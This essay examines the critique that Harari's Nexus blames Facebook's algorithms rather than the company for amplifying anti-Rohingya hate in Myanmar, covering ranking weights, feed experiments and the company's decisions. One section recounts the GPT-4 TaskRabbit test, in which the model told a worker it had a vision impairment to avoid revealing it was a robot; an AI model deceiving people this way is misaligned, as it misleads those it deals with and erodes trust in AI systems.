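# The objection that Harari's Nexus gives algorithms agency instead of the companies behind them

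## What does Harari say about Facebook's algorithms, and what do critics object to?

In *Nexus* (2024), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gives particular weight to the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, in 2016 and 2017. He writes that Facebook's algorithms "decided" to spread hatred, and he treats the episode as evidence that AI is an agent rather than a tool. Critics reply that people at Facebook designed the software, set its goal and used it to sell advertising, and that saying the algorithms decided leaves those people out. The wording matters because people tend to look for a remedy where they have put the blame.

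Harari's admirers include some of the people who run the companies he writes about. Immerwahr (2024) recalls in *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, promoted *Sapiens*, Harari's best-known book. In *Nexus*, Harari attacks what he calls the naive view of information, the belief that more information leads by itself to more truth. He thinks computers make the problem worse because they do more than store and carry messages. He writes in the prologue that knives and bombs do not choose their victims, whereas AI can make decisions and so replace the humans who used to make them. The passage is reproduced in a reader's collection, *Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus* (2025). He uses "agent" to mean something that makes decisions and produces new ideas by itself, whether or not it is conscious.

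### The Rohingya and the Facebook feed

About 88% of Myanmar's people are Buddhist and about 4% are Muslim, according to official figures cited by Lee (2019), yet Buddhist nationalists argue that Islam threatens the country's character. The Rohingya come from Rakhine state, on the border with Bangladesh. In 2017, after attacks by a Rohingya armed group, the army carried out a series of "clearance operations" there. Soldiers unlawfully killed thousands of people, burned entire villages and committed widespread sexual violence, according to the Carnegie Endowment's timeline of the crisis. They drove more than 700,000 people from their homes. A United Nations fact-finding mission later concluded that the campaign warranted prosecution for genocide, as Schissler notes.

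For many people in Myanmar at that time, Facebook was the internet. Changes in the telephone network about five years earlier had brought much of the population online for the first time. Schissler describes Facebook as having a de facto monopoly just before the violence. Fink (2018) shows in *Dangerous Speech, Anti-Muslim Violence, and Facebook in Myanmar* how Buddhist ultranationalists used the platform to stoke fear, make hateful views seem normal and facilitate attacks. Users with ties to the army spread similar material.

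Software called a ranking algorithm selects which posts, videos or groups a Facebook user sees and in what order, so users do not simply see the newest posts first. In outline, such software gathers the posts a user could see, estimates from past behaviour how likely the user is to react to each one, turns the estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. According to Gizmodo, Facebook's system takes into account more than 100,000 signals, some common to all users and some specific to one person's habits and friends.

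The company's staff choose what the score rewards. At Facebook they have largely chosen engagement, which is measured by activity such as likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Engagement keeps people on the platform, where they see advertisements. Hao (2021) explains in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* that models that maximise engagement also favour controversy, misinformation and extremism, because people like outrageous material. The result is usually called amplification, which means that a post reaches more people than it would have without the ranking algorithm.

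### The Myanmar passage

Harari begins with Facebook's 2018 admission, after years of playing down its role, that it had not been doing enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. He quotes the statement and finds it evasive. It may sound like an admission of guilt, he writes, but it shifts most of the responsibility to the users who wrote the hateful posts and leaves Facebook guilty only of failing to moderate them. He says it omits "the problematic acts committed by Facebook's own algorithms". *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, published in an advertising consultant's newsletter, the Monday Morning Memo, reprints an abridged version of this argument.

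Harari attributes actions to the algorithms to make his accusation against Facebook more serious. The company says it failed to restrain other people, and Harari answers that its own software took an active part. Any fair version of the objection has to take this into account.

Harari thinks "acts" is the right word because Facebook's algorithms in 2016–17 were making "active and fateful decisions by themselves". He argues that this made them more like newspaper editors than like a printing press, which prints whatever the printer sets in type, or a radio set, which plays whatever the station transmits. The algorithms repeatedly recommended posts by Wirathu, a Buddhist monk and anti-Muslim agitator, to hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison with editors fits in one respect, since ranking a feed is like laying out a front page. But an editor has an employer, and few people would excuse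 a newspaper's owner just because the editor chose the headlines.

Harari contrasts Wirathu with another monk, Vithuddha, an abbot who sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims in his monastery. When rioters surrounded the building and demanded that he hand over the Muslims, he reminded the crowd of Buddhist teachings on compassion and, as he recalled in a later interview, said that they would have to kill him too. Men like Vithuddha were competing with men like Wirathu for attention online, and Harari calls the algorithms "the kingmakers" in that contest. In his account, they chose what went to the top of the feed, which content to promote and which groups to suggest. He argues that they could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes, but "they decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy ...".

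Harari first calls the software "Facebook's algorithms", but in the closing lines he calls it only "the algorithms" and doesn't mention executives, engagement targets or advertisements. Someone who reads the passage as an extract sees two kinds of monk competing and software deciding between them. The extract also ends before pages 199 and 200 of the book, where, as *Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus* records, Harari gives some of the responsibility to Facebook's engineers and executives.

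### The objection as an argument

Laid out in steps, the complaint runs like this:

1. Facebook chose the goal that the ranking algorithm served, built the system and earned the revenue.
2. The statement that "the algorithms decided" mentions none of these facts.
3. Readers who accept the statement will therefore blame the wrong party and look for the wrong remedy.

The facts about the company are well supported, partly by evidence from inside it. *Age of the machines* (Jarvis, 2022) reports a talk by Frances Haugen, a data engineer who leaked a large cache of Facebook's internal documents. She said that around 2008, people's friends and relatives were not producing enough material to keep them regularly on the site, and the company wanted more screen time. In her account, Facebook came to give the most reach to the most extreme ideas through "a whole bunch of individual choices for business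 reasons". An employee wrote in August 2019, in a leaked document quoted by Amnesty International, that there was compelling evidence that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. That was two years after the worst of the violence, so the document is better evidence of how the product worked than of what anyone at the company had in mind in 2017.

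Haugen also said that Facebook's people "didn't set out to do it", which weakens the objection a little. A company can choose a goal without choosing every result of pursuing it, and Facebook's staff may never have wanted Wirathu at the top of anyone's feed. Harari locates the decision at the step where the software found by trial and error that outrage served its target, while his critics locate it in the choice of that target. The two sides could agree on every fact about the engineering and still disagree about which step to call the decision.

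The critics' narrower claim, that Harari's wording gives the algorithms agency, is true of the sentence with "decided" in it but much less true of the whole passage, which opens by accusing Facebook of dodging blame. Amnesty's 2022 report on the same events puts the company in that role. In the sentence that Fortune (2022) quotes from it, the grammatical subject is Meta, the company's name since October 2021, which contributed to the abuses "through its dangerous algorithms and its relentless pursuit of profit". Amnesty found that the company had actively spread and amplified hatred, and had not merely failed to delete it. Harari wanted to bring this same graver charge, and Amnesty brings it without describing the software as deciding anything, so the critics can fairly say that he did not need the verb.

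### Who holds which part

Few reviewers of *Nexus* make the whole argument, and some who seem to come close are making a milder point. Killian Fox, in the *Observer* in September 2024, found the book a penetrating critique with "curious blind spots", including how little Harari mentions capitalism. Fox's complaint is about an omission, and it doesn't commit Fox to the view that describing algorithms as making decisions shields anyone from responsibility.

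Robyn Arianrhod is milder still. In Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024), she observes that Harari prefers historical comparisons to linking the problems of AI to "neo-liberalism running amok" (neo-liberalism is roughly the policy of leaving markets to themselves). But she credits him with showing that power in the new networks lies with a handful of under-regulated corporations as well as with algorithms, and she quotes his description of how ranking by engagement put an hour of lies above ten minutes of truth. When she discusses Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used flawed automated methods to pursue welfare recipients, she faults both the politicians who hand their compassion and diligence over to an algorithm and the people who wrote the code.

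Anoush Margaryan's *AI is not an agent* (2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, directly challenges Harari's vocabulary. It responds to his appearance on the American television programme *The Daily Show*, where he repeated that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan reserves the word "agent" for beings that act with forethought and intention and can reflect on what they do. She argues that talk like Harari's takes agency from individuals and transfers it to machines, "or more accurately", to the people who design and control the machines, a point she credits to the philosopher Thomas Fuchs. She adds that the way people talk about AI affects how they build and regulate it. Her argument covers much of the objection to *Nexus*, but she focuses on who gains power when the public accepts this framing, not on the related question of who escapes blame, and she does not discuss Facebook or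 Myanmar.

Electe's *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* states the objection most fully and bluntly, though it is a technology vendor's newsletter and lacks the standing of a scholarly review. It argues that people choose the objective a model optimises. When a feed fills with outrage, engineers answering to a business have repeatedly tuned the system to maximise the time users spend on it, which the business sells. On this view, calling such a system an alien intelligence tells a "ghost story" in which nobody in particular is responsible, and the talk of agents "quietly absolves the agents who actually decide". The newsletter argues that the mistake also affects policy, because people who fear a mind inside the machine will ask for containment and guardians instead of trying to change the incentives.

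Some of this criticism is fair, since Harari writes in his prologue of "algorithmic spirits" that may escape human control. But he also objects there to the old fables of summoned powers because they encourage people to "abdicate responsibility", and he points out that humans invented both the sorcerers and the algorithms. He had seen the danger that Electe describes, whether or not his later wording avoids it.

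Electe's other main argument is weaker. Electe uses Harari's own example of the European witch hunts to argue that the printing press decided nothing and that the guilt lay with the sellers of sensational pamphlets, the officials who printed forms with blanks for the names, and the authorities who found the panic useful. Harari would agree about the press. But in his chapter on Myanmar, subtitled "How Computers Are Different from Printing Presses", he argues that ranking software, unlike a press, selects content, and the witch-hunt example doesn't address that claim.

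Electe's own account of Harari's remedies also weakens its critique. It reports that he has called for an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, with compulsory safety tests before release, and later for watchdog institutions. Tests before release burden manufacturers, so the proposal, whatever its faults, suggests that Harari's vocabulary has not made him forget that the machines have owners. Electe is also a vendor, so it has an obvious interest in rejecting a regulator, as its critique does in the end.

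Other hostile reviews make different criticisms. Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, attacks the scholarship as shallow. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* says that Harari stacks the deck in favour of AI and against human agency. Although this sounds close to the objection, it concerns his forecasts of how easily AI could overpower people. Immerwahr, in the extract from his *Atlantic* review on Book Marks, finds the book's vision of catastrophe arresting but wonders whether such a broad view is of practical help.

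The worry behind this objection predates *Nexus*. *Machines for the Evasion of Moral Responsibility*, a 2017 essay from The Frailest Thing, draws on the political thinker Hannah Arendt to discuss people who do harm without grasping what they are doing. It argues that algorithms, apart from their technical function, symbolize an ideology that encourages this thoughtlessness. The objection to Harari extends the worry from the people who run such systems to the public that reads about them.

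Reviews provide only limited evidence on whether readers of *Nexus* come away blaming the wrong party, since they are a small and unrepresentative sample. One review closely fits the prediction that readers do. *'Nexus', by Yuval Noah Harari*, in Tasmanian Times, allows that hate-mongers wrote the posts but concludes that "it was the algorithm – dumb AI – that caused the slaughter". The reviewer treats Facebook only as the owner of a feature and leaves the army, whose soldiers did much of the killing, out of the account of the violence. But Frank S. Robinson, in Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, explained what happened by pointing to advertising revenue and systems that engineers had built to promote engagement. *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain* excerpts Dennis Duncan's *New York Times* review, which drew from *Nexus* the lesson that society must not leave AI to the technology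 companies.

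## What does Harari mean by "agent, not tool", and does a ranking algorithm qualify?

Harari's claim about the Facebook feed applies a general argument that he has repeated, with much the same examples, since *Nexus* appeared. The argument starts from a definition of a tool. In July 2026 he told El País, in Jiménez Barca's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), that a tool is something a person holds and fully controls. Even dangerous tools, such as the knives and bombs in his prologue, make no decisions. He made the same point that October in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), saying that whether nuclear energy produces cheap electricity or mass death is "a human decision".

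Harari says that all earlier inventions were tools in this sense and that AI is not. "You invent an atom bomb, you decide which cities to bomb," he told Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 Noema interview, but he said an AI can start to make such choices itself. In *Nexus*, he lists decisions that computers already make about people, such as whether to give them a mortgage, a job or a prison sentence.

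Harari adds that AI invents things. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but not write a new commentary on it. His evidence that AI can invent includes AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a Go champion in 2016 with what he described to Jiménez Barca as a new way of playing. By his definition, AI is an agent because it both decides and invents.

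The conclusion follows if what the algorithm does counts as deciding, but Harari contrasts it with easy cases. Harder ones are a landmine, which goes off under whoever steps on it without a human choosing the victim at that moment, and a thermostat, which runs the heating all night while its owner sleeps. Few people would call either an agent, so the absence of a human making the final selection can't be enough for agency. Harari's answer, which he gave to Gardels, is that an AI "learns and changes by itself", and that if people can anticipate everything a system will do, it isn't AI. Learning does separate a ranking algorithm from a landmine. But this answer also shifts the argument from deciding to unpredictability, and plenty of unpredictable things, such as rivers in flood, are not agents.

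Harari has not always used the word "tool" this way either. In September 2023, a year before *Nexus*, Fortune (2023) quoted him telling a London audience that AI was "the first tool in history" of its kind. He was just as alarmed then, which suggests that his alarm does not depend on whether he calls AI a tool.

### Deciding without feeling

Harari separates intelligence from consciousness, which lets him say that an algorithm decides things, even though many people would say that deciding requires an inner life. In *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*, from the Lex Fridman Podcast, he defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals, such as winning at chess, driving a car or diagnosing a disease. Consciousness is the capacity to feel things such as pain and pleasure. In a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, he worried about an AI that is superintelligent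 "but completely non-conscious". So when he says that an algorithm decided something, he means that it processed information and selected an option that served a goal, not that it felt or wanted anything.

In the same conversation he said that there is no morality without consciousness. If that is right, an unconscious ranking algorithm could make decisions in his sense without being guilty of them, and any guilt would lie with someone else.

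Margaryan's stricter definition has four parts, which match the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of human agency. Forethought means anticipating the likely results of an action, and intentionality means acting on a plan of one's own. Self-reactiveness is the ability to check one's conduct against a standard and correct it. Self-reflexivity is the ability to judge whether one's own aims are worth having. A 2016 feed ranker had at most a little forethought, since it predicted clicks, and it could not judge whether clicks were worth pursuing.

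*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) reaches the same verdict with a similar definition, which also requires a moment of conscious decision. It argues that AI systems behave deterministically unless their developers build in randomness, but this reason is weak because a deterministic process can still produce a result that no developer foresaw. Its better reason is that manufacturers and operators modify a system that fails to serve its purpose, which is how people treat tools.

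Much of the disagreement arises because Margaryan and Harari use "agency" in different senses. Margaryan can accept that Facebook's software selected posts without a person approving each one, and Harari's argument doesn't require the software to have meant any harm. He told Gardels that the algorithms "were given the task" of increasing engagement, which concedes that their goal came from outside. But he doesn't always keep to his own definition. In a New York Times essay of September 2024, reproduced by Picciano (2024) in *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?*, he wrote that the algorithms began to "deliberately promote" content that provoked greed, hate or fear. "Deliberately" implies agency in Margaryan's sense, which nothing in Harari's own argument supports.

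The remaining engineering question is how much of the result came from the goal people set and how much from what the software learned.

### How the score works

The score that a ranking algorithm gives a post is a weighted sum. The software multiplies the predicted probability of each kind of reaction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of an angry reaction × probability of an angry reaction) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

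Employees choose the weights, while the software learns to estimate the probabilities by adjusting itself until its predictions come closer to what users do. It can predict well from who shared a post and who has reacted to it so far, without having to represent what the post means.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a user could see either a sermon on compassion or a hateful post.

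| Invented post | Chance of a like | Chance of an angry reaction | Chance of a comment | Score with weights 1, 5, 15 | Score with weights 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sermon | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Hateful post | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

The hateful post ranks well above the sermon with the first set of weights and below it with the second. The user, the posts and everything the software has learned are the same in both cases, and only the company's weights have changed.

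A single correction may not be enough in this example. If the company sets the weight of anger to zero but leaves comments at 15, the hateful post still ranks higher, by 0.49 to 0.25, because people argue underneath it. And a hateful post shown to people who agree with it may collect likes and hearts instead of angry faces, so the weight on anger hardly matters. This is a real possibility for anti-Rohingya posts in Myanmar, where many readers were sympathetic to the message.

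Facebook's actual weights became public in October 2021, when Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reported on leaked documents. Facebook had introduced five emoji reactions, among them "love", "haha" and "angry", in February 2016. From 2017 its ranking algorithm counted each of them as worth five likes. In 2018 the company cut the weight of each to four likes. In September 2020 it reduced the weight of "angry" to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active on the site as before.

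Facebook was therefore using the factor of five in 2017, the year of the army's worst attacks on the Rohingya. A better-known overhaul, which Facebook called "meaningful social interactions", gave up to 30 points for a substantial comment, but it came in January 2018 and cannot explain what people in Myanmar saw the year before. The published weights also don't show how any particular post ranked there.

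Twitter also chose how much each reaction would count. In the part of its ranking code that it published in 2023, the weights for predicted reactions were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and minus 369 for a report to moderators. A reply counted as much as 27 likes, whether it was friendly or furious. The negative weight shows that a company can also mark a post down for the reactions it expects.

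### Does the ranker pass Harari's own test?

A ranking algorithm meets the part of Harari's definition about decisions, in a weak sense. The software chose which posts to show each user, based on patterns that nobody had written down for it. No employee picked a particular post for a particular user, and no employee could have done so for millions of users.

A feed ranker does much worse on invention, because it puts existing posts in order and writes nothing. Harari concedes in the essay that Picciano reproduces that these algorithms had "only limited capacity" to produce content by themselves. He might reply that they invented a strategy, much as AlphaGo found winning moves that its designers had not taught it. He told Gardels that nobody instructed the algorithms to spread hatred, that Zuckerberg did not intend it, and that they "discovered" that hate, fear and greed keep people looking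 at the screen.

But "discovered" is a historian's description of the result in hindsight. The ranker had no category for hateful posts and no finding about them. It had many separate estimates of who would click on what, and hateful posts got high total scores because of how people behaved and what Facebook gave points for. AlphaGo's designers set it the goal of winning at Go and got a program that did so, whereas Facebook's designers set a goal that they treated as a stand-in for what users valued. The damage came from the goal they had chosen, because it differed from what users valued.

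The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" offers a way to defend Harari's verbs without any claim about minds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the practice of attributing beliefs and desires to any system whose behaviour can be predicted well by doing so, as people do successfully with chess programs. For a feed ranker, the desire that predicts best is to pursue whatever its weights reward. If the ranker wanted to spread hate, it would keep promoting hateful posts after the weights changed. In the invented example it switches to the sermon at once, and Facebook's own feed became less toxic when the company stopped rewarding anger. Anyone who describes the ranker this way has to mention the people who set the weights. Harari can still say that the software "decided" which post would earn the most points, but that is a weaker claim than "They decided to spread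 hate-filled conspiracy theories".

### What experiments have found

The best recent evidence on whether engagement ranking favours hostile material comes from Twitter, now called X. In a study published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023 and compared the tweets that the ranking algorithm put at the top of each person's feed with the newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's selections expressed anger, against 52% of the newest ones, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, against 38%. Users said the selected political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer these tweets to the newest ones.

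That supports Harari's claim about amplification, though the differences are moderate, because about half of the political tweets in the unranked feed already expressed anger. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility went down, but the feed may also have become more of an echo chamber.

Effects on what people think are harder to find. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, writing in Science in November 2025, built a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hatred of political opponents or hostility to democracy, and the extension moved those posts up for some volunteers and down for others. Volunteers who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder towards the opposing party on a 100-point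 scale, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. The researchers compared this to about three years of ordinary change in American public opinion. They didn't need X's cooperation or any retraining, so a rule that someone applies at the last step can be enough to have this effect.

Other experiments have found no such shift. In a study published in Nature in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned roughly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the ranked feed increased their engagement and made some of their political opinions more conservative, but had no significant effect on hostility between parties. In the closest test of Facebook itself, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 American election. These users spent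 less time on the platform and saw less uncivil content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

These results are compatible. Changing the order of a feed reliably changes what people see, but doing so for a few days or weeks changes their attitudes slightly or not at all. None of the experiments measured violence, and none took place in a country where most people used the internet mainly through one company's feed and an army was spreading propaganda on it. The experiments give good support to the claim that engagement ranking promotes hostile posts, but they don't show how much that promotion contributed to the killing in Myanmar.

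### The CAPTCHA story

Harari's other favourite case involves a much more capable system. In his New York Times essay, he describes a test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It had to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. GPT-4 could not solve the puzzle, so in Harari's words it "went on the online hiring site TaskRabbit" and contacted a human worker. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Harari concludes that the model had the equivalent of a "theory of mind", meaning it could work out how things looked to another person and use this to manipulate them.

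The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the test for OpenAI. GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a researcher carried out the steps for it and relayed messages. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through the evaluators' write-up in her newsletter in 2023 and found far more human direction than the popular story suggests, including that a person had pointed the model towards TaskRabbit. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also stated that early tests had found the model "ineffective at autonomously replicating" and acquiring resources, the ability the evaluators were looking for.

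The part of the story about the lie holds up. Nobody told GPT-4 to claim a vision impairment, and when the researcher asked it to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. This fits Harari's two criteria better than anything a feed ranker did, because the model produced a new sentence that served a goal and answered the worker's suspicion. The story is wrong, though, to suggest that GPT-4 set out on its own to hire someone. Harari did not invent that suggestion, since OpenAI's summary also said that the model messaged the worker. But he repeated it and left out the researcher who did the browsing, much as the last lines of the Myanmar passage leave out Facebook's engineers.

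By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, planning the steps, using other programs and correcting their own mistakes. Harari's word "agent" suits them well, and they even have rough counterparts to Margaryan's forethought and self-regulation. But Facebook's ranker in 2016 only scored posts that people had written, using weights that other people had set. It could not plan, use anything outside the feed or take more than one step towards a goal.

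## Who decided what in Myanmar?

People made most of the decisions that shaped Facebook in Myanmar, and many of those decisions can be dated. On 25 August 2017, a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts and the army began the worst of its violence. The dates matter because some of the best evidence about Facebook's software comes from documents that employees wrote two or three years later.

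### Before the attacks of August 2017

Facebook became dominant in Myanmar largely because phones became cheap. About 1% of the population used the internet in 2012, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). The government then let in two foreign phone operators, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Operators offered Facebook free of data charges to win customers, and the head of one operator told Reuters that it did so entirely on its own initiative. David Madden, founder of the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar, said in Frontline's 2018 interview *David Madden* that phone shops would set people up on Facebook when they bought a SIM card. He thought most of the growth happened by itself, although a Facebook employee worked with the operators to give the app a prominent place.

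In July 2016 Facebook and a state telecoms agency launched Free Basics, which let people use a simple version of Facebook and a few other services without data charges. But Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) notes that about 10 million people in Myanmar were already using Facebook by then, so Free Basics can't explain how Facebook came to dominate.

Another decision from 2016 gets less attention and may have done more harm. Facebook brought in Instant Articles, a programme that paid publishers a share of advertising money based on how many clicks and views their articles got inside Facebook. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who worked at Phandeeyar, found that legitimate news organisations ran six of the ten websites in Myanmar with the most engagement on Facebook in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. Clickbait sites replaced them, and many claimed that Muslims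 were hiding weapons in mosques. Rio said that some of the owners had no political aim and only wanted the income.

Facebook chose to rank by engagement well before most people in Myanmar came online, and it applied that choice there as elsewhere. Amnesty found no evidence that the company did anything to damp down its algorithms in Myanmar before the 2017 violence.

The company also chose how many people to employ to read Burmese. Reuters pieced together some of the numbers from employees' messages and from former staff:

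| Date | Reviewers who spoke Burmese | Facebook users in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 1.2 million |
| Early 2015 | 2 | |
| Later in 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million |
| 2016 | Not disclosed | 11 million |
| 2017 | Not disclosed | 15 million |
| June 2018 | About 60 | 18 million |

In 2015 that was roughly one reviewer for every 1.8 million users. Before then, most of the people who reviewed Burmese posts spoke English, and one told Reuters that when hate speech came up they would say, "I don't know the language." *An Ugly Truth* by Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, which Amnesty International cites, gives a total of only five Burmese speakers in April 2018, perhaps because it leaves out some contractors. Meta has never published a figure for 2017. Its net income that year was $15.9 billion, so it could have afforded more reviewers.

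### The warnings

The first warning Amnesty lists came in November 2012, when Htaike Htaike Aung, of the local technology group MIDO, raised the problem of hate speech with Facebook's director of global public policy. A year later the Australian film-maker Aela Callan took the problem to a vice-president at headquarters. In July 2014 Wirathu shared a false report that Muslims had raped a Buddhist woman in Mandalay, and two people died in the riots that followed. The government tried to contact Facebook, failed, and blocked the site. Facebook's policy director for the region flew in later that month.

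Matt Schissler, then a researcher in Yangon, spoke at Facebook's headquarters in March 2015. Over lunch, an employee asked him whether the platform could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it was a real possibility. In May, Madden told staff there that Facebook might become in Myanmar what radio had been in Rwanda, where broadcasters helped to incite the genocide of 1994. He repeated the comparison in January 2017, when he and his colleagues also told the company that people were misusing the platform deliberately and systematically. Staff promised to look into it and come back with something substantive, but Madden told Frontline that they never did.

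In June 2017, two months before the attacks, Facebook staff told Rio that the company reviewed reported posts within six hours on average. Phandeeyar then tested this and found that most reports took more than 48 hours to get an answer, if they got one at all.

Nearly all these warnings were about posts that Facebook failed to take down. In January 2017 Madden's group asked for reporting tools that worked, a compulsory app update and a better emergency process, but by his account they didn't ask for a different ranking algorithm. But they knew that something was helping the posts spread. Madden told Amnesty International that they had pointed out how quickly dangerous content went viral, and Schissler had written in a 2014 paper about the "invisible algorithms" that filter what people see.

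Facebook's researchers knew more about that side of the problem. In 2012 they altered the feeds of 689,003 users and found that this affected their moods. According to a 2016 internal presentation, which the Wall Street Journal reported in 2020, Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all cases of users joining extremist groups. One line read, "Our recommendation systems grow the problem." The same research had found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups. This shows that some staff knew before August 2017 what recommendations could do, but not that anyone had connected this with Myanmar.

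The company did little in response to the warnings. It hired a few more reviewers, published its rules in Burmese in September 2015, and supported a local campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", by issuing digital stickers that users could put under hateful posts, with messages such as "Think before you share". But activists noticed that posts with stickers were becoming more visible. Frenkel and Kang report Schissler's explanation that the algorithms counted a sticker as another sign that people were enjoying the post.

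That account comes from activists, not Facebook's data, but it fits how engagement scores work. It is the clearest known case in Myanmar of software producing a result nobody intended. Staff wanted the stickers to discourage hatred, and apparently nobody thought about how the ranking algorithm would count them.

### The army, the monks and their audience

The army's commanders directed the 2017 operations, and soldiers did most of the killing, with help from some local civilians. The army was also a main producer of the propaganda. In October 2018 the New York Times reported that hundreds of military personnel had spent years running fake accounts and pages about news and celebrities, which they filled with inflammatory posts timed for when most people would be online.

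The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar later examined part of this operation in *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), which covers 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017. The investigators concluded that the army had used a secret network to spread fear and hatred in a "systematic and coordinated" way, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). They counted more than 10,000 hate messages, according to Rohingya Vision's *IIMM announces Myanmar military’s spread of anti-Rohingya hate speech*.

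On 1 September 2017, while the operations were under way, the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on his official Facebook page that Myanmar "has no Rohingya race". By the end of the year the page had more than 1.3 million followers.

Wirathu belonged to Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist organisation that was also very active on Facebook. He told BuzzFeed in 2016 that without the internet, not many people would know his opinions. Rio found that pages apparently linked to the army and to Ma Ba Tha used clickbait headlines, asked followers for likes and shares, and tagged many accounts at once. Both also paid Facebook to promote posts. Some of the amplification therefore came from people who understood what the ranking algorithm rewarded and deliberately exploited it. This doesn't fit well with a story in which the algorithm picks a winner between two monks.

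The civilian government took part too. After the August attacks, the official page of its leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, regularly carried graphic photographs of dead villagers, with claims that "extremist Bengali terrorists" had killed them. "Bengali" is a slur that presents the Rohingya as foreigners.

Ordinary users supplied much of the engagement. The researcher Raymond Serrato studied 15,000 posts from a group of 55,000 Ma Ba Tha supporters and found that interactions with posts tripled on 24 and 25 August 2017. In September, Buddhists and Muslims received chain messages warning each community that the other was about to attack, and mobs then attacked Muslim houses and a mosque in two towns. These messages spread through Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service, where users forward what they receive, so feed ranking played no direct part in delivering them.

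### What the UN and Facebook's own assessors found

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN Fact-Finding Mission, said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, as Time reported. The mission's report that August called the role "significant", a weaker word. It named the army's commander-in-chief and five generals as the main suspects. It also found that the civilian government had let hate speech thrive and so "contributed to the commission of atrocity crimes", according to Euronews (2018).

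The mission's longer account, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), describes the link between hate speech and real violence as "more than circumstantial". The investigators also reported a post to Facebook four times. It called a human rights defender a traitor, and users commenting on it were demanding the person's death. Each time, Facebook replied that the post broke no rules.

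On 5 November 2018, Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR found that Facebook had become "a useful platform for those seeking to incite violence", but added that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". It attributed the abuse to a minority of users. Facebook responded by admitting that it had not been doing enough, an admission that Harari quotes and finds evasive. The company had already told Reuters in August that it was "too slow to respond to the concerns raised by civil society".

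The UN mission did not examine Facebook's algorithms, though writers often cite it as if it had found them at fault. Chris Sidoti, one of its three members, told Amnesty International that the mission had no information at the time about how the algorithms worked. BSR didn't account for them either, and human rights specialists have criticised it for that. Both the mission and BSR found in 2018 that people had used Facebook to spread hatred and that Facebook had failed to stop them, which is close to the company's own version of events.

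### What the leaked documents add

Amnesty's report goes further because it draws on the internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. The one that deals most directly with Myanmar is "Video Time Spent in Myanmar", dated 12 November 2020. Staff had investigated a video by Wirathu and found that more than 70% of its views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video when one ends. "We are actively recommending divisive and inciting content," the document reads. Chaining more than tripled the video's views if none of those views would have happened otherwise, but the effect could be smaller because some viewers might have found the video anyway.

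This is strong evidence of amplification, but it dates from three years after the massacres and concerns a video player, not the order of posts in the feed. Facebook had banned Wirathu in 2018, so the evidence also shows that both moderation and recommendations failed. Staff responded by switching off chaining in Myanmar.

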